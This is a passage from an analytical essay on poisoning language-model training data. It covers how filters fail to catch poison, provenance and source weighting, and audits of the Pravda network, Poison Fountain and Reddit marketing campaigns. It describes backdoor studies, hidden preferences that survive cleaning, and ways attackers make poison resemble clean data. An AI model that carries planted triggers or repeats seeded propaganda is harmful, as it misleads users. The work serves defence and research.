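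The low figures don't mean that the filters detect poison. Most of Poison Fountain's text resembles technical documentation, and the rule that removed most of it removed genuine documentation even more often. Ordinary pages scored low partly because only 28.1% were in English. Zhang and colleagues also ran three published poisoning attacks through the filters, and the survival rates of poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points.

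Deduplication was effective only against the tarpit that served the same few pages under many addresses, where it cut 179 captured pages to 55. The other two sites generated new text for each address or each visit and lost only 16 of 525 pages. The researchers didn't train models on any of this material, so its effect on a model is unknown.

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough to inspect more closely, but automatic filters haven't done well there either. A common method removes text that a language model predicts poorly, on the assumption that poison is unusual. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter of this kind, set to discard no more than 5% of clean examples. The filter caught 2.8% of the poison in one dataset and none in two others, because the poisoned examples were more predictable than the clean ones. A filter for unusually predictable text might have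 caught many of them, but a developer wouldn't know in advance whether the poison would be more or less predictable than clean text.

Another method removes the examples on which the model still has a high loss after some training. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), discarding half of the dataset this way removed 48% of the poison, no better than discarding half at random. Three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge also did poorly on crowdsourced data in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026). Most versions of these tools found no poison, and the best scored 0.378 on a scale where 1 means finding every poisoned example with no false alarms. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues tried 11 ways of cleaning a dataset and found none that reliably removed a hidden preference, although lowering the share of poison weakened it.

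These researchers chose poison that resembles ordinary data, so cruder attacks may be easier to catch. The results still fit the argument that comparison works only if poison looks different from clean data. An attacker can try to remove that difference to get past a filter, but has less control over where the text comes from.

### Defences that act on the source

The simplest such defence is a *provenance record*, which lists the address, date and supplier of every document and stays attached to the document through cleaning. It lets a developer act on outside information, though it doesn't detect poison by itself. People had named all three captured sites in public posts, so a developer with good records could have deleted everything from them. Searching for known poisoned text would have missed most of Poison Fountain's output, because the service writes something new for each visitor.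 Records are especially useful for pretraining data, since Hu and colleagues found that later training on clean data left their backdoors almost intact.

A record of origin can also separate a page's own text from what visitors added. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments during text extraction, or filtering them more strictly than the article above them. On a news site or blog, this would discard little useful text and would block the route they measured. It wouldn't work on forums, where visitors write nearly all of the useful text.

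They also suggest comparing successive crawls of the same page and treating newly added visitor text as riskier. Waiting for a later crawl would give moderators time to remove spam, as a review period would for Wikipedia. But legitimate discussions also grow between crawls, and a page that appears in only one crawl can't be compared with another version.

A developer who doesn't want to exclude doubtful sources can give them less weight by keeping only some of their pages or by repeating trusted ones. If the developer keeps a random tenth of the pages that accept anonymous comments, each planted comment has a tenth of its former chance of inclusion, so an attacker who needed 190,000 attempts now needs 1.9 million. If the developer instead repeats trusted pages ten times, the poisoned share of the corpus also falls, but every planted document remains in it. Only the first method is likely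 to help against an attack that needs a fixed number of poisoned documents.

Choosing the weights is harder. Konstantinov and Lampert's method compares each source with a checked dataset, which may be too small to reveal light poisoning. Weights could instead be based on reputation, but Carlini and colleagues call any idea of which domains to trust "ad-hoc at best". An attacker can also take over a lapsed domain and inherit its good reputation.

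### What narrowing to trusted sources costs

In the model above, ten sources with a 0.1% chance each of being compromised have a 1% chance that at least one is, compared with 63% for 100 sources at 1% each. A short list of secure sources would therefore be much safer against an attack that needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents. But finding enough text is difficult. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied about 2.4 billion tokens to Olmo 3's corpus, less than 1% of what Souly and colleagues used to train a 13-billion-parameter model.

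Nobody seems to have trained comparable large models with and without a list of trusted sites. The closest evidence concerns quality filters, which also discard most of the web. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied several standard filters to a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl. One kept 13% of the tokens, and the strictest kept 2.1%. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if trained for long enough.

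For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that this reversal would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs. Developers with today's compute budgets therefore still gain from discarding poor text. As those budgets grow, discarding it will sacrifice more model performance, and so will a security policy that excludes most of the web.

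The benefit of unfiltered data came from text that was messy but mostly honest. Large models tolerated random strings and even learned from pages with shuffled words, but Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn the wrong capital of France if enough pages state it. They looked for such errors by matching web pages to exam questions. On average, a medical genetics question matched 2.8 pages that supported the right answer, 0.23 that contradicted it, and about 25 that did neither. Honest text therefore mostly supports the right answer, but few of the pages that mention a subject address any particular claim about it, so a planted falsehood could make up a much larger share of the pages that address the claim than of all pages on the subject.

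Limiting a corpus to a list of trusted sites would exclude many falsehoods, but it can also make poisoning more damaging. The list would leave out specialist blogs and small archives that contain the only honest answers to some questions, so if a false claim got in through a listed site, fewer pages would contradict it. The choice of sites is also shrinking. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that more than 28% of the most actively maintained, critical sources in C4 became fully off-limits to AI crawlers between 2023 and 2024.

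## Reported campaigns and sources that are not independent

Reports of real poisoning campaigns often confuse two ways in which a web page can affect a chatbot. In data poisoning, the page is in the training data and changes the model itself, so the effect can outlast the page. A chatbot can also find the page through a live web search while answering a question. This is not data poisoning, because the model stays the same, and the effect ends when the page disappears or the developer blocks the site.

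Timing can show whether a chatbot picked up a false claim in training or by searching the web. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. Gathering a corpus and training a large model takes longer than a day, so the chatbots must have found the page by searching, even though Schneier's title refers to training data.

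### The Pravda network

The best-known campaign is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The French agency Viginum traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its English sites had only 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the network was probably aimed at language models and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

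NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither. Only 56 answers, or 12%, linked to a Pravda article containing a false claim.

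The evidence suggests that the false answers in NewsGuard's audit came mostly from live search, although reports such as Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) and the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* presented the audit as a finding about training. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, only two weeks before NewsGuard published the audit. The news site Mezha reported that McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote the audit, later blamed a rise in false answers on chatbots' use of real-time search results. Two of the ten chatbots cited no sources, so some of their false answers may have come from training, but the same claims were circulating outside the Pravda network.

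Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. They gave 13 prompts to four chatbots, several times each and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% linked to a Pravda site. The links appeared in answers to narrow prompts about details that mainstream news had not covered, but not in answers about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to *data voids*, subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that unreliable ones dominate the search results. A data void is the search equivalent of a high local share.

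They suggest data voids as an alternative explanation to deliberate grooming, because the network seems to translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk rather than pick neglected subjects. But an operator who republishes millions of articles will fill many voids without targeting any of them. The distinction matters for judging the operator's intentions, but much less for predicting what a chatbot will repeat.

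Audits in 2026 also gave mixed results. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reported that the think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a sanctioned Russian organisation. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects chosen because they were data voids.

| Audit | Answers | Questions | Answers that repeated the claims |
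|---|---:|---|---:|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 450 | 15 false claims; a third of the prompts sought misinformation | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 | 13 prompts, ten of them from NewsGuard or on very specific claims | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 | Claims from one Russian organisation | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | 256 | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | 70–71% |

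The audits counted different things. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it urged caution, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. GDI counted any repetition, but Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. In the Demos study, another 31% of answers used the organisation's claims without attribution.

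The choice of questions probably matters even more. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions about recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, and found that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". GDI picked questions that honest sources had hardly addressed, such as whether Russia had captured a Ukrainian village called Volnoye. In eight answers to that question, Mistral sometimes reported the capture as fact and sometimes found no evidence for it.

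### What reached the training data

These audits provide little evidence about training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), is more informative. It found that Common Crawl held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 had come from a single monthly crawl, they would have made up only 0.002% of its roughly two billion pages. If they passed Olmo 3's cleaning at the average rate for all pages, about 4%, some 1,500 would remain.

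DFRLab compares this threat with the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor. But no honest text contradicted that backdoor, whereas many honest pages discuss the war in Ukraine. Ordinary fine-tuning also removed most of the slant in the experiments by Graf and colleagues. About a thousand articles might therefore have little effect on a model's answers about a well-covered subject, but more on its answers about a claim nobody else has addressed. DFRLab expects the articles to skew future models but has not shown that they do.

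Its researchers also looked for traces of propaganda in a finished model. They gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta without chatbot training, the opening of a known article and checked whether it produced the rest. The model's training data end in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so they tested older campaigns:

| Material | In Common Crawl | Result |
|---|---|---|
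| An article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of the Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | Not reproduced |
| Articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms | Pages without the article text, in those checked | Not reproduced |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release, carried by Glassbridge sites | Readable text | Reproduced almost word for word |

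The Glassbridge articles failed because their text appears only after a browser runs a script, and Common Crawl's software doesn't run scripts.

If a model continues a long passage almost exactly, that is strong evidence that it trained on the passage, but not that the passage came from a particular site. The RT article and the press release may have appeared on many other sites. Failure to continue a passage is much weaker evidence that the model didn't train on it, because models don't memorise all their training data. Even a model that can reproduce an article won't necessarily repeat the article's claims when asked about the subject.

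To show that a campaign had changed a deployed chatbot through training, investigators would at least have to turn off web search and ask about claims that appeared only in the campaign. Testing a similar model trained before the campaign began would also help. Even then, outsiders usually couldn't confirm that the planted pages were in the corpus or work out their share of it, because most developers disclose only broad categories of data. Finding no effect wouldn't rule out a backdoor either, because the investigators wouldn't know the trigger.

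### Many sites with one owner

NewsGuard counted 150 Pravda domains in March 2025. NewsGuard's *Mistral Le Chat AI chatbot repeats falsehoods half the time* reports that the network had 370 sites by April 2026, 286 of them active. The sites carry the names of cities, countries and politicians, and publish in dozens of languages. But the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) describes the pages as automated and largely identical. If one operator can put the same article on every site, the sites count as one source.

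This apparent variety is useful to propagandists. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who has run fake local news sites, told a meeting there in January 2025, "The more diverse this information comes, the more that this affects the amplification." In this practical case of the Sybil attack, a developer who followed the NSA guidance and trusted material because it appeared on many websites could mistake the network's repetition for independent confirmation.

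We can estimate how much common ownership matters by counting owners instead of sites. In the earlier model of independent compromises, let wᵢ be the share of the corpus that comes from owner i. If damage grows as the square of the poison share, the expected damage is

p² + p(1 − p) × Σwᵢ²,

where p is the chance that any one owner's sites are compromised. With S equal owners, Σwᵢ² is 1/S, as before. With unequal owners, 1/Σwᵢ² gives the *effective number* of sources.

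Suppose a corpus comes from 1,000 sites of equal size, and one company owns 370 of them. The effective number of sources is about seven. At p = 1%, the expected damage is 0.15%, compared with 0.011% if every site had a different owner. The 0.15% figure assumes that the company is no more likely to cause harm than any other owner. If the company is the attacker, 37% of the corpus is poison.

A developer who knows who owns the sites can remove them together. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions. They also filtered Russian-language text by topic, and knew of no earlier model whose developers had filtered out state propaganda in this way. But they relied on investigators who had already exposed the Pravda network, and NewsGuard warns that the network keeps adding domains.

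Removing the network's sites also leaves the material they copied available on other sites. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages by whether they supported a Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of domains missed most of the supporting results because mainstream sites carried such material too. GDI had a similar problem when it blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches. In 34 matched pairs of answers, the number that drew on those sites fell from 30 to one, but the number that agreed with the false claims did not clearly change. The Decoder reported that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025, then began using the network's posts on the Russian social platform VK.

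All three cases concern search, but crawlers collect copies too. Honest publishers add to the problem when they syndicate news stories, print press releases or mirror one another's pages. Deduplication removed about 75% of the documents that passed Olmo 3's first filters. Many of these were probably repeated captures of the same page, so the figure doesn't show how much text different sites share. Deduplication limits how often a model sees the same article, but translations and thorough rewrites can get through. A corpus can therefore contain versions from a dozen sites that all relied on the same original.

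### Many people with one aim

In campaigns against AI, by contrast, separate people work towards the same goal. Poison Fountain, which The Register first reported in January 2026, asks website owners to add links that feed faulty text and code to AI crawlers. According to The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, the project's organisers are industry insiders. The person who told The Register about the project works for a major US technology company and asked to remain anonymous, so it is hard to check how many people are involved.

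Poison Fountain was inspired by the work of Souly and colleagues, whose 250 malicious documents were designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The Register's summary, that a few malicious documents can "degrade model quality", is therefore misleading. Poison Fountain's errors have no such trigger, so they would have to reduce a model's quality in general, which is the kind of damage that dilution limits best. Even a poison share of 0.1% would take millions of documents in a large corpus, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* found only a few hundred from such sites in Common Crawl. Nobody has shown that Poison Fountain has harmed a trained model. Faulty code for a little-used programming library might have more effect, because there would be less correct code to outweigh it.

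The Reddit group r/poison gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026). The group describes itself as a place to discuss data poisoning and AI scrapers, while AdNews describes a coordinated effort to spread misinformation. AdNews names one success, in which DuckDuckGo's AI search summary reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This shows an effect on search, but doesn't show that any model learned the claim in training.

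If just 1% of the group's followers wrote one post each, they would produce 460 posts, more than the 250 documents in the backdoor experiments. But to plant a backdoor, the posts would have to pair the same trigger with the same response. Jokes about different subjects would do little to reinforce one another. Volunteers could agree on a target, but a large public group would struggle to keep it secret from developers.

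People with a commercial motive may not need to coordinate. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported that companies selling peptides had flooded a biohacking forum on Reddit with promotional posts. Rival sellers want customers to choose different brands, but they all benefit if a chatbot describes peptides favorably. Reddit is attractive to such sellers because it is among the sites that chatbots cite most often, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026).

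This breaks the assumption that an attacker holds only a few sources. In the theorems on grouped data, α has to include every source that pushes in the same direction, whether or not the people behind them are working together. α can also grow as chatbots become more popular, because more companies have a reason to influence them. Adding forums won't lower α if the same kinds of sellers are active on all of them.

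### One supply for several models

Developers also share sources. According to DFRLab, Common Crawl supplies much of the text for models from outside the leading companies, and OpenAI also lists it as a source. Based on the shares of web pages, academic PDFs and code in Olmo 3's published mix, its effective number of channels is roughly 1.7. Anyone who tampered with the web archive itself could therefore affect most of the corpus at once.

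A shared crawl exposes some models to more poison than others, because developers clean it differently. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, one cleaning recipe kept about half of Poison Fountain's text and another kept almost none. Developers who download the same cleaned dataset don't get this protection, because any poison that survived the cleaning reaches all of them.

Suppose ten developers each gather their own data, and each dataset has a 1% chance of being compromised. The chance that at least one is compromised is 9.6%, but the chance that all ten are compromised is practically zero. If the developers all use the same dataset, both chances are 1%. Sharing doesn't raise the risk for any one developer, but it makes the models fail together, so a user who checks one chatbot's answer against another's may get the same falsehood twice. Something similar already happens with live search. Six of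 the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested repeated a false claim that Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social, in many cases citing Pravda articles.

Synthetic datasets are also not independent if the same model wrote them. If one model writes ten datasets on ten subjects, a hidden trait in that model could affect all ten. Draganov and colleagues found no cleaning method that reliably removed such a trait. Commercial developers don't appear to publish how much of their text comes from each generator, or how much of their web data overlaps with their competitors', so outsiders can't tell how many models a single compromise would affect.
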